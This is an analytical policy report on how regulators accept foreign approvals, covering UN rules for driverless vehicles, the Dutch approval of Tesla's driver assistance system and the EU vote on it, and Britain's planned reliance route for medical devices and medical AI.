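Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 treaty whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Once Japan approves the taxi, the taxi counts as meeting the regulation in every other member country that applies it. Switzerland can't ask for a second safety case just because it would have judged the first one differently. If Switzerland finds that the taxis on sale don't match the approved type or the regulation, it can notify Japan, which must act, and it can ban sales until the fault is corrected.

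A developer can apply for approval from an authority outside its own country. Tesla, an American company, applied to an authority in Europe for approval of its driver assistance system. The authority then faces the same obstacles to auditing a foreign developer as any host regulator, and other countries depend on how well it overcomes them.

None of this has legal force yet for driverless vehicles. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many of the treaty's members object. It will not bind members that object or that announce they won't apply it from that date. At the time of the June vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at about one month, which conflicts with the notice.

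The EU can use UN regulations in its own approval system as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring in the new regulation soon after its adoption.

### National rules under the 1998 Agreement

The United States, China and Canada take part through a second treaty, from 1998, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Its members agree on a technical text, in this case GTR 26, and each is then expected to start a process for putting some or all of it into its own law. A member that concludes it can't sends the World Forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Members can also set stricter rules.

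If the Japanese company took its taxi to the United States, the approval from Tokyo would have no legal force. The company would itself certify that the taxi met the existing federal standards, and no federal official would have to read the safety case before sale. In December 2024, the United States wrote performance concepts from an earlier one of these templates, GTR 20, into a federal rule but kept self-certification, as the vehicle suppliers' association MEMA (2026) pointed out in its comments on the new draft.

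Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn GTR 26 into law, though it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. NHTSA has begun to revise its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, but a company could follow every chapter without having to show its safety case to anyone.

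China is taking the opposite approach. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft template, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A common template could still save the Japanese company work by letting it reuse much of the same evidence in both countries, but each government would decide for itself what that evidence proves.

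### Strains on recognition

#### Local traffic law

A brake works the same way in Osaka and Zurich, but traffic rules differ. The taxi has to obey Swiss law, but Japan grants the approval, so under No. 185 Japanese officials may have to judge whether it handles Swiss trams and priority rules correctly, even though the Swiss authority knows those rules better.

Regulators have been working on this problem for an older and narrower regulation, UN Regulation No. 157. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car in its lane while a person stays ready to take over. One proposal would reinstate the approving authority's duty to inform other countries before it approves a system for use on their roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, Germany wanted to see the corresponding text in the new driverless regulation before developing the idea further.

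An April 2026 version gave the receiving authorities at least 30 days' notice and 30 days to comment. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, opposed compulsory advance notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they were willing to share safety documentation and a list of the countries whose rules the car met.

By July the two groups had submitted a text that kept the 30-day notice. It also required manufacturers to explain how they had identified each country's traffic rules and what testing they had done for that territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The working party adopted an amended version in September. Countries have a right to comment but not a veto. Thirty days should be enough for a Swiss official to notice that the car's response to a Swiss road sign was never tested, but it is very little time to examine how the company trained the system.

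#### Confidential files

Authorities in the 1958 system share documents through DETA, a secure database that holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities. Under UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cyber security, an authority must upload information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and other authorities then have 14 days to comment. A similar exchange for driverless vehicles would help the Swiss authority ask better questions. But an approval document is much less informative than the hazard analyses and records of failed tests behind it, and a company will be reluctant to give dozens of governments copies of those.

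The company that applies for approval may not have the whole file either. Many driverless vehicles combine one firm's driving system with another firm's car. In an October 2026 paper, the UK and its vehicle approval agency examined whether an authority could approve the driving system as a separate unit, which could avoid repeating the same assessment for every car that uses it. They also warned that firms might withhold information and that it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

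#### Uneven skill

Judging a safety case takes more expertise than measuring a stopping distance, and not every authority has that expertise. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive approvals. The British representative answered that it applied only to those that grant them. This is reasonable, since the receiving authority doesn't carry out the audit, but it means a country can be bound by an assessment its own staff can't evaluate. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 Agreement but doesn't issue type approvals.

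A manufacturer with a choice of authorities might prefer a lenient one, or one with a short queue. The UN's main response so far is a guidance document, which is meant to help authorities apply the rules in the same way but creates no new obligations. The drafters sent it to the World Forum in November 2026, and adoption is planned for March 2027, so No. 185 may take effect about two months before the guidance is adopted. Authorities can also compare their practice in a series of workshops that began in October and will run until November 2028.

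#### Disputes over approvals and audits

The lane-keeping proposals would send disagreements to the 1958 Agreement's procedures, which work best for disputes over what the regulation's wording means. A dispute over whether the evidence for the taxi is good enough would be harder to settle, particularly if only one side had read all of it.

Authorities may also disagree about the audit of the company. In September 2026 industry groups objected to a proposal to have the same authority certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicles. They argued that companies would need two or three approvals of the same system, and that nobody had settled what happens to the other certificates when an authority challenges one. The proposal has some merit, though, because an official who has examined the development process is well placed to notice when the car doesn't match it. The drafting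 group has listed mutual recognition of safety management systems for its next phase, which runs to January 2029.

### The EU and British alternatives

The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles has applied since 15 September 2022, according to Burges Salmon's *EU type approval for automated driving systems*. It is more specific than the UN rules and includes numerical test scenarios. As adopted, it covered a narrower group of vehicles, mainly those that drive themselves within a set area or along a set route, and those with automated parking.

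EU authorities needed help to apply the text consistently. The European Commission (2025) published an interpretation document in early 2024 and an addendum on safety management and remote management a year later. A second addendum covers the authority's own tests and the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. EU authorities needed these three documents even though they share a single body of law, so the wider membership of the 1958 Agreement will probably need more than one.

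The EU regulation also leaves member states in charge of how driverless vehicles circulate in traffic and operate in local transport services. A city can therefore keep an approved shuttle off a difficult street without disputing the approval. Swiss law has a similar safeguard. Since March 2025, it has allowed driverless vehicles on routes that the authorities have approved, so the Japanese taxi could have a valid vehicle approval but no approved route in Zurich.

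Britain keeps more of the safety decision for itself. It belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so it may have to accept Japan's approval of the taxi as a vehicle. But under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must separately authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and must first decide that it can travel safely and legally in the places and conditions concerned. The government can use the foreign approval as evidence, which is closer to reliance than to recognition. In 2025 it said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

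The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and that company must be of good repute and have sound finances. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt. Prosecuting managers in another country could be difficult, but the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without a foreign court's help.

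## Accepting another country's approval: Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

The UN rules for driverless vehicles have not yet taken effect, but European authorities have spent much of 2026 deciding whether to trust one authority's judgement of a less automated system. On 10 April the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Despite the old name, it is a driver assistance system. It can steer and control speed in city traffic and on motorways, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

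RDW had no American approval to draw on, so it had to assess the system itself. Other European states then had to decide whether RDW's assessment was good enough to accept. About a dozen states now allow the system, and an EU vote planned for 15 December 2026 could extend the approval to all 27 member states.

### UN Regulation No. 171 and the Article 39 exemption

UN Regulation No. 171 sets requirements for systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Like No. 185, it is part of the 1958 Agreement's system of recognition. Drivers who have watched the car handle many junctions correctly may start to rely on it too much and look at a phone instead of the road. The regulation requires measures against this, including visual, audible and tactile warnings (Electrek, 2026). The manufacturer must also report safety-critical incidents to the authority and send it performance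 reports at least once a year.

Tesla's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep their eyes on the road. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), it does not fully comply with Regulation No. 171, so Tesla needed an exemption. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's vehicle approval law, allows exemptions for new technologies that conflict with existing rules. The applicant must explain the conflict and present test results showing at least equivalent safety. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways.

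The procedure has four steps:

1. One country's authority grants a provisional approval, valid only in that country, and sends the European Commission and the other states a file with the safety case for the exemption and the test results.
2. Any other state may accept the provisional approval for its own roads.
3. The Commission drafts a decision, and the states vote on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
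4. If the states approve it, the system becomes legal throughout the EU. If they reject it, the provisional approvals lapse after six months.

Until the vote, each state can practise reliance. It can read the Dutch evidence, ask questions, run its own tests and say no. A favourable vote replaces reliance with recognition, which also binds the states that voted against it.

The vote could affect other manufacturers as well. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that Article 40 of the same law would then require the Commission to start adapting the rules that stood in the way, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation No. 171. A decision about one company's exemption could therefore lead to the regulation generally allowing hands-off driving in cities.

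### RDW's assessment

RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing. RDW used its own equipment and tested on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system switched on.

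RDW's testers cannot have driven most of the 1.8 million kilometres, because covering that distance in 3,000 hours would mean averaging 600 km/h. At a more realistic 50 km/h, they would have covered about 150,000 kilometres. Most of the mileage evidence presumably came from Tesla's test vehicles, so its value depends on how well RDW checked it.

RDW says its staff assessed whether Tesla's data was complete, accurate and verifiable, and validated the process Tesla used to collect it. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, which compared test vehicles using the system with recent Tesla models without it.

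RDW has been less clear about how much the result depended on Tesla. According to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. RDW's own explanation, which is more believable, is that it checked Tesla's data and then used it in combination with its own tests. Another authority should work from this second account, because it shows that there is a manufacturer's dataset to ask for.

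RDW also softened its conclusion. In its first public explanation of the approval, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly and continuously. By June, RDW called it "at least as safe". The June wording is closer to the legal test, since Article 39 requires only equivalent safety. Neither statement means that a driver using the system is safer than an attentive driver without it.

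The monitoring that RDW relies on checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the driver's hands are free to take the wheel. The system gives an inattentive driver a series of warnings and eventually locks out one who keeps ignoring the road. Another authority can test this part of the safety argument with a few cars and some volunteer drivers.

It is harder to tell from outside what RDW learned about Tesla's development process. RDW's two public explanations deal almost entirely with the product and its performance data, and do not describe an audit of how Tesla trains the software or decides that a new version is ready for release. RDW may have examined both, but a state that wants to rely on a process audit should first confirm that one took place.

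RDW has also increased its monitoring since the approval. Tesla must for now report monthly instead of yearly, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". In late November, RDW said it still had not needed to intervene over such an incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). An authority that wants to use this record needs RDW's definition of "relevant" and a calculation of what that mileage can prove.

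### What other authorities could see

Other regulators could see more of the evidence than the public could. They were entitled to the Article 39 file, and Tesla also sent its own safety research directly to regulators. RDW presented its case to the EU committee on 5 May, but no vote followed. The national authorities were to review the Dutch information first, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026).

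The public had RDW's explanations and whatever journalists could obtain through records requests. RDW says it cannot always disclose the substance of an approval, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Tesla wanted a firmer guarantee and asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026).

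Tesla has legitimate reasons to protect its data, but secrecy makes it riskier for other countries to rely on an approval. If only a few officials can read the analysis, fewer people can spot a mistake in it, and a small authority may be unable to show the file to a university statistician who could find one. A better compromise would be to publish the test methods and summary results and let outside experts examine the driving data under a confidentiality agreement.

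Other states could examine the Dutch approval before accepting it, and they took very different amounts of time to do so. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had all accepted it by 12 June, about two months after RDW granted it, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Finland took seven months. In June its transport agency, Traficom (2026), said it had been assessing the approval and had discussed it with Tesla and RDW, but could not yet decide. Finland accepted the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). By then Tesla had agreed to lower the system's speed margin, so Finland accepted a more restricted product than the early adopters had.

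Accepting the approval early may still be reasonable, since a small country could spend a large part of its testing budget repeating Dutch work and learn nothing new. RDW official Bernd van Nieuwenhoven argued that "if it's good enough for the Netherlands, it's good enough for Europe", according to EVwire. Dutch streets are demanding in some ways, since many are narrow and full of cyclists, but tests there reveal little about how the system would handle a mountain road in January. At the May meeting, Nordic regulators asked about winter safety, speeding and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misled consumers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026).

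The Dutch approval covers the European software, which RDW says is not comparable with the American version. Tesla's defenders can use this difference to play down the two American federal investigations that ETSC cites, one of them into the system running red lights, but it also weakens any safety claim based on American mileage. The investigations remain relevant to the development process, because Tesla decides in both markets when software is ready and how to respond to a fault.

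### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics from its own publications. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the figures considered them misleading, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). The reviewers said that one of Tesla's claims, that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers, rested on invalid comparisons.

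NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied Tesla had given it misleading data. DutchNews' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. The June findings showed that regulators could not rely on Tesla's own summaries without checking them. This did not make the approval wrong, because RDW could have based its decision on other evidence even if Tesla had sent it bad marketing figures.

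A second Reuters investigation, published in October, examined the research Tesla had produced specifically for Europe. Tesla had compiled an "evidence dashboard", which it said it shared with EU regulators in April. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the work for Reuters and found serious faults in it, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

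#### Engineers compared with ordinary owners

Tesla compared cars in which its own professional engineering drivers used the system with all the Teslas that ordinary owners drove across Europe, so any difference could come from the drivers as much as from the software. An engineer who knows that the system hesitates at a certain kind of roundabout can take over early, whereas an owner might not discover the problem until they have to brake hard halfway round.

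A fairer study would compare similar drivers on similar roads, with the system on for some trips and off for others. It would include what happens just after a driver takes over, because the system may have caused a near miss at that point even though a human was steering.

RDW's assessment may share this weakness, because it also compared test vehicles with ordinary Tesla models. RDW does not say in its explanation who drove the test vehicles or how its experts allowed for differences between drivers. A receiving authority could settle this by asking RDW.

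#### Stand-ins for crashes

Tesla's European sample was too small to compare crash rates. The researchers put the distance driven with the system in the tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, against hundreds of millions for manually driven Teslas. Tesla therefore counted other events as stand-ins for crashes:

- use of the horn
- low use of the indicators
- rapid acceleration or braking
- automatic emergency braking
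- hard cornering

When crashes are rare, it is reasonable to use other measures in their place, but each one needs a known connection to danger. The researchers considered horn and indicator use poor signs of crash risk. A driver may honk at somebody else's bad parking, and software that signals at every turn could score well and still pull out in front of a van. Hard braking is a better measure, but Claims Journal notes that its relationship to crash rates is not well established either. Tesla had not sought outside peer review of its data or its method of analysis.

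All seven researchers said the study provided no evidence for the central claim of Tesla's campaign in Europe, that the system prevents fatal crashes. This lack of evidence does not show that the system is dangerous, but an authority cannot count it in Tesla's favour, because Article 39 requires evidence of equivalent safety.

### Pressure on the Dutch review

The October investigation drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. During the Dutch review, Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive. It also pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the testing, according to Claims Journal. Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill as well (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). That amount is within the cost range Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lowest level of AI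 audit, and is small for a company of Tesla's size.

On 22 November 2025, Tesla also applied pressure in public by posting about RDW on X. RDW (2025) replied that the two had agreed on a schedule under which Tesla was expected to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but that nobody yet knew whether the schedule would hold. The approval came in April, so RDW did not simply rush to meet the date.

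Some of RDW's emails referred to "shared" or "mutual" objectives with Tesla. Five experts in autonomous vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently". It added that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence or thoroughness.

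RDW is right that it had to work closely with Tesla, since it needed the company's cars, data and engineers. Polite emails are weak evidence of bias. It would be more serious if Tesla had persuaded RDW to drop a test RDW needed. Another authority can check this by asking for the first test plan, the final one and the reason for each difference. It should be suspicious of any change that saved Tesla time and has no technical explanation.

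The pressure on RDW matters more because so many states depend on its work. Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide their own votes. If twelve authorities accept one assessment, a government may count twelve approvals that all rest on a single full investigation, and any mistake in it would affect all twelve.

### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

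ETSC objects both to the evidence and to how the EU is deciding. On 12 June it wrote to the transport ministers of nearly every member state, urging them to get answers about the system's safety before accepting the Dutch approval.

ETSC first wanted evidence for RDW's claim that the system makes roads safer when drivers use it correctly. EU law already requires new cars to have crash-avoidance technology. According to ETSC, independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assisted driving adds any safety benefit beyond that. ETSC also wanted evidence that the system does not create new risks. It argued that American investigations and footage from Dutch roads suggested that the system does, and that drivers could set it to help them break the speed limit.

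The demand for an added benefit is stricter than Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety. A minister could still reasonably apply the stricter test, because Article 39 does not oblige a state to accept a provisional approval before the EU vote.

ETSC's complaint about the procedure is harder to answer. The committee meets behind closed doors, so safety groups have no formal opportunity to see the evidence, question it or state their position. Confidential data is a good reason for closing part of a meeting, but not for preventing the public from commenting on whether hands-off driving in cities is desirable. ETSC also wants independent crash investigations with published findings. At present, much of what other states learn about a crash could depend on what Tesla reports and how RDW interprets it.

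### The changes of November 2026

The states that had not accepted the Dutch approval had a strong bargaining position. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so with a few allies they could have kept support for the measure below 65%.

Germany and France both objected to features visible from the driver's seat. Under the approval RDW gave in April, a driver could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. In October the German transport ministry agreed to support the system if Tesla limited the margin to 10% and changed the name, according to *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026). France initially said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced in September that it would run its own tests.

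On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes at Tesla's request (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The maximum speed margin fell from 50% to 10%, and it now resets to zero each time the driver starts the car. Later that month RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). The system also warns inattentive drivers earlier.

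These improvements came about because some states refused to accept the Dutch judgement as it stood. However, the lower margin helps only if the car identifies the speed limit correctly, and a Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. A car that reads a 50 km/h sign as 70 could still drive far too fast even with the margin at zero. Belgium had accepted the approval months before this finding.

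RDW decided that the first set of changes did not require amending the approval, because it found no negative effect on how the system works or drives. It then informed the nine other EU states that had accepted the approval, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Leaving the approval unamended was sensible for changes that made the system more cautious. But a state that accepts an approval also relies on the first authority to judge later software updates, which may alter how the car drives.

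#### The vote on 15 December

The EU committee postponed its discussion until 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). As of 5 December, the states had not voted. The Commission was preparing a draft decision. Jakobi reports that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide approval.

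On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour. His ministry had asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France and prompt attention to French drivers' feedback, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla has met Germany's two published conditions, and Italy has accepted the Dutch approval. Approval looks likely because these are the EU's three most populous members, but together they have less than half its population. Sweden said earlier in the year that it might oppose the system over its handling of speed limits.

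### A checklist for a receiving authority

A receiving authority should do most of its work before it votes or accepts the approval. Until then, the developer has to show that the product is safe enough. Once the approval is binding, a state that wants to restrict the product will generally have to show that it is dangerous.

The authority does not need to repeat all 1,000 test runs. The tests most worth repeating are those whose results could differ on local roads and those on which the whole safety argument depends. For Tesla's system, these would be the tests of speed-limit reading and driver monitoring. The authority should use ordinary drivers for some of them, because the developer's engineers are unlikely to misuse the system as a tired commuter would.

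| Subject | What to request | What to repeat or check | What would justify refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Each rule the product does not meet, with the evidence of equivalent safety | Whether the evidence covers every rule on the list | A safety rule with no evidence of an equivalent |
| Test programme | The first and final test plans, the reasons for changes, and all failed tests | A sample of the tests, chosen without telling the developer | The first authority dropped an important test without a technical reason |
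| Safety statistics | The underlying data, the choice of drivers and roads, and the definition of each event | The analysis, using comparable drivers and roads | The claim of equivalent safety fails under a fair comparison, or nobody may check it |
| Driver monitoring | Results from trials with distracted and tired drivers | Trials with ordinary drivers, at night and in sunglasses | Drivers can look away for dangerously long periods without a warning |
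| Local conditions | The signs, traffic rules and weather covered by earlier tests | Drives on local roads, including in winter | The system often breaks local rules and the developer will not restrict its use |
| Development process | Any process audit, and the procedure for releasing updates | The findings, by questioning the people who did the audit | No independent assessor has examined the process and the developer refuses an inspection |
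| Use after approval | The monthly reports, incident definitions and advance notice of updates | The reports against police and insurance records | The developer will not share reports of serious incidents |

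## Accepting another country's approval: medical devices and medical AI

European governments have spent months on a single Tesla system. A medical device regulator oversees many thousands of products and cannot give each one that much attention, so it needs standing rules on whose approvals to accept and what to check itself. Britain is now writing such rules, which will cover bandages and hip implants as well as AI programs that read scans.

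### From shared information to recognition

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can use a foreign authority's work in ways that range from only exchanging information to recognition. The closer the arrangement is to recognition, the more of the decision the host regulator hands over. As an example of information exchange, *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) reports that the MHRA and the FDA announced in June 2026 that they would place liaison officers in each other's organisations.

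| Arrangement | What the host regulator still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Everything | Liaison officers at the MHRA and the FDA |
| Sharing an audit | What the audit report means for its own market | The Medical Device Single Audit Program |
| Reliance with a shortened review | Whether the foreign approval is good enough for this product and these patients | Britain's planned route for American, Canadian and Australian devices |
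| One-way recognition | Whether to act if a problem appears later | Britain's acceptance of devices approved for the EU market |
| Mutual recognition | The same, but the partner also accepts the host's approvals | The EU and Switzerland until 2021 |

The MHRA's consultation paper *Medical devices regulations* (2026) follows the World Health Organization in saying that recognition should be based on evidence that the foreign authority's requirements are sufficient to meet the host country's own. A regulator that chooses recognition therefore has to judge a whole foreign system at the start, and may never examine an individual product before it is sold.

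### An American AI product on Britain's planned route

Suppose an American company has FDA clearance for a program that reads chest X-rays and flags patients who may have tuberculosis, and it wants to sell the program to British hospitals. The MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on 8 May that would let the company use that clearance to get a "certificate of international reliance", which would replace the ordinary British assessment.

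The draft accepts authorisations from the United States, Canada and Australia, and leaves EU approvals to a separate scheme. A device that entered the Australian register because of a Japanese or Singaporean authorisation is not eligible, according to Casus Consulting (2026), which advises device makers. Without that exclusion, Britain could rely on an Australian decision that relied on a Japanese one.

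A device takes one of three routes, depending on its risk and type. Makers of the simplest devices declare compliance themselves. The other two routes require a certificate from an approved body, an organisation the MHRA has designated to assess devices. Software takes the third route, which has the most checks.

Britain's draft would generally keep medical software in Class I, the lowest risk class, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). But in Casus Consulting's summary, Class I software can use the reliance routes only if it has a measuring function. Under the domestic rules, makers of Class I devices can generally declare compliance themselves, so some programs might reach hospitals without any outside review. The rest of this example assumes that the X-ray program falls into a higher class.

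#### What the approved body checks

The company must give the approved body evidence of its American authorisation, a certificate for its quality management system, and up to five years of safety data from the program's use. The approved body then confirms that the FDA has authorised the program, that the company has classified it correctly under British rules, and that the plan for monitoring it after sale meets British requirements. It also checks the safety data for emerging serious risks. If it finds one, it cannot proceed until it has evidence that the company has addressed the risk.

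The draft exempts devices on this route from the usual documentation rules, so the company does not have to prepare the full British technical file. The approved body could therefore issue a certificate without seeing the training data or the detailed test results. The quality certificate shows that an auditor has examined the company's general procedures but may reveal little about how the engineers chose their X-rays or checked the diagnoses attached to them.

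Software makers must also compare the patients, users and places of use in the two countries, and show that any differences will not make the product less safe or effective. For an AI product, this may be the most valuable requirement in the draft. Casus Consulting lists the comparison among the documents the maker supplies, but not among the points the approved body must confirm. If the final rules do not require the approved body to check the comparison, a weak one could get through.

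#### What is left to the MHRA, and when the route opens

The MHRA acts mostly after the certificate is issued. The company must appoint a representative in Britain, who registers the program with the agency, and must follow British rules on monitoring and incident reporting. The MHRA can still intervene if it has safety concerns, as Abreo (2026) explains in *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations*. The certificate stops applying if the FDA suspends or cancels the program's authorisation, or if the company withdraws the program from use in the United States.

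The company will have to wait to use these routes. In October 2025, the MHRA said in *Patients to benefit as UK and US regulators forge new collaboration* that they would open from 2027. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* (2026) gives a later expected date of mid-2028, with adoption of the regulations planned for December 2026 and most of the other provisions taking effect in June 2027. The reliance route is due to start 18 months after ministers make the regulations (Trotter and Read, *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026), so a delay in Parliament would push it back further.

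### What a 510(k) clearance proves

The FDA has three main ways of letting a device onto the American market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The third route, called 510(k) after a section of the device law, is for devices that resemble one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Most medical AI products reach American hospitals through 510(k).

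Under 510(k), the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many makers show equivalence without a clinical trial. The US Supreme Court said in 1996 that the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". That slightly overstates the point for the modern process, since the FDA can ask for performance data, but the process still centres on the comparison with the predicate.

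A host regulator that relies on a 510(k) clearance accepts this standard of proof. If the predicate missed one case of tuberculosis in five, a new program that also misses one in five might well count as equivalent. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains of comparison for AI devices in The Lancet Digital Health in 2023 and found that more than a third of the devices had been cleared by direct comparison with a product that used no AI.

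### Why the MHRA first excluded software and then admitted it

The MHRA's *Statement of policy intent*, issued under the previous government, excluded any software, with or without AI, that the FDA had cleared under 510(k) by comparison with a predicate. AI products with other kinds of authorisation could qualify, but only after a shortened assessment that included a review of their training and test data. The MHRA probably excluded 510(k) software because similarity to an older program is weak evidence about a learned system trained on different examples.

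The exclusion would have shut out most American medical AI. In a consultation that ended in January 2025, the MHRA asked whether to admit this software if it passed a stricter British equivalence test. Of 287 respondents, 59% agreed and 19% disagreed, according to the MHRA's *Response to international reliance, UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* (2025). Some opponents thought the test too strict, while others wanted additional scrutiny of software that uses AI. The government decided to admit the software if its maker could demonstrate "entire equivalence".

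According to Abreo, the draft regulations treat two devices as equivalent only if their technical, biological and clinical characteristics are comparable, including their design, principles of operation and clinical use. The devices must also have no clinically significant difference in safety or performance, unless the maker introduced the difference as an improvement. The approved body applies this test to the same equivalence argument that the company gave the FDA.

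The X-ray program might pass if its predicate was a similar program for the same disease. It would probably have trouble passing if its predicate was conventional image software without machine learning, because the two work on different principles. So the British test should reject some of the loosest American comparisons. But it still measures similarity, so a program could pass by closely resembling a mediocre predicate.

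The MHRA's earlier statement proposed a review of training and test data, but Casus Consulting's list of what an approved body must confirm under the 2026 draft does not include one. The MHRA has opened the route to many more AI products and, according to that list, dropped the check from which it would have learned most about how developers built them.

### Updates under a change control plan

AI developers often want to retrain a product after it goes on sale. A predetermined change control plan lets a regulator approve some of these updates in advance. In the plan, the developer describes what it may change and how it will assess each change. The maker of the X-ray program might propose to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tuberculosis cases in a fixed set of test images. Teaching the program to look for lung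 cancer would be a new use, so it would need a new authorisation.

Britain's draft makes these plans optional. If the American company includes one in its reliance application, the approved body must confirm that the FDA has accepted it, and the plan must also meet the British rules. Updates within the plan should then stay covered in both countries. A company that has no plan, or whose update goes beyond its plan, should expect to need permission in both countries. The MHRA's proposal for a similar reliance route for some EU-approved devices would have required a new application after any substantial change.

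A plan can work well in one country and badly in another. If the fixed test set contains only American X-rays, retraining could improve the program's results in Ohio but worsen them in Bradford, even if the company followed its plan fully. An approved body could prevent this by asking for British images in the test set before issuing the certificate.

The two countries can also end up using different versions. If only the FDA has accepted the plan, American hospitals may get an update while British ones keep the old version. Safety data from the United States would then describe a different program from the one used in Britain. Huawei's equipment in Britain raised a similar problem, because it ran software that other countries' inspectors might never have examined.

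### Recognition of the CE mark

Most devices sold in Britain will never need the reliance route. According to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026), more than 90% of devices registered for use there carry a CE mark, which shows they meet EU requirements. On 21 October 2026, the government announced that it would accept these devices indefinitely, with no British review before sale.

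The announcement has not yet changed the law. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the change needs legislation and Parliament's approval, which the MHRA hopes to have before 30 June 2028, when the first of the existing time limits expires. The plan covers devices that comply with the EU's current regulations. For devices approved under an older EU directive, Britain intends to follow the EU's own deadline, currently the end of 2028.

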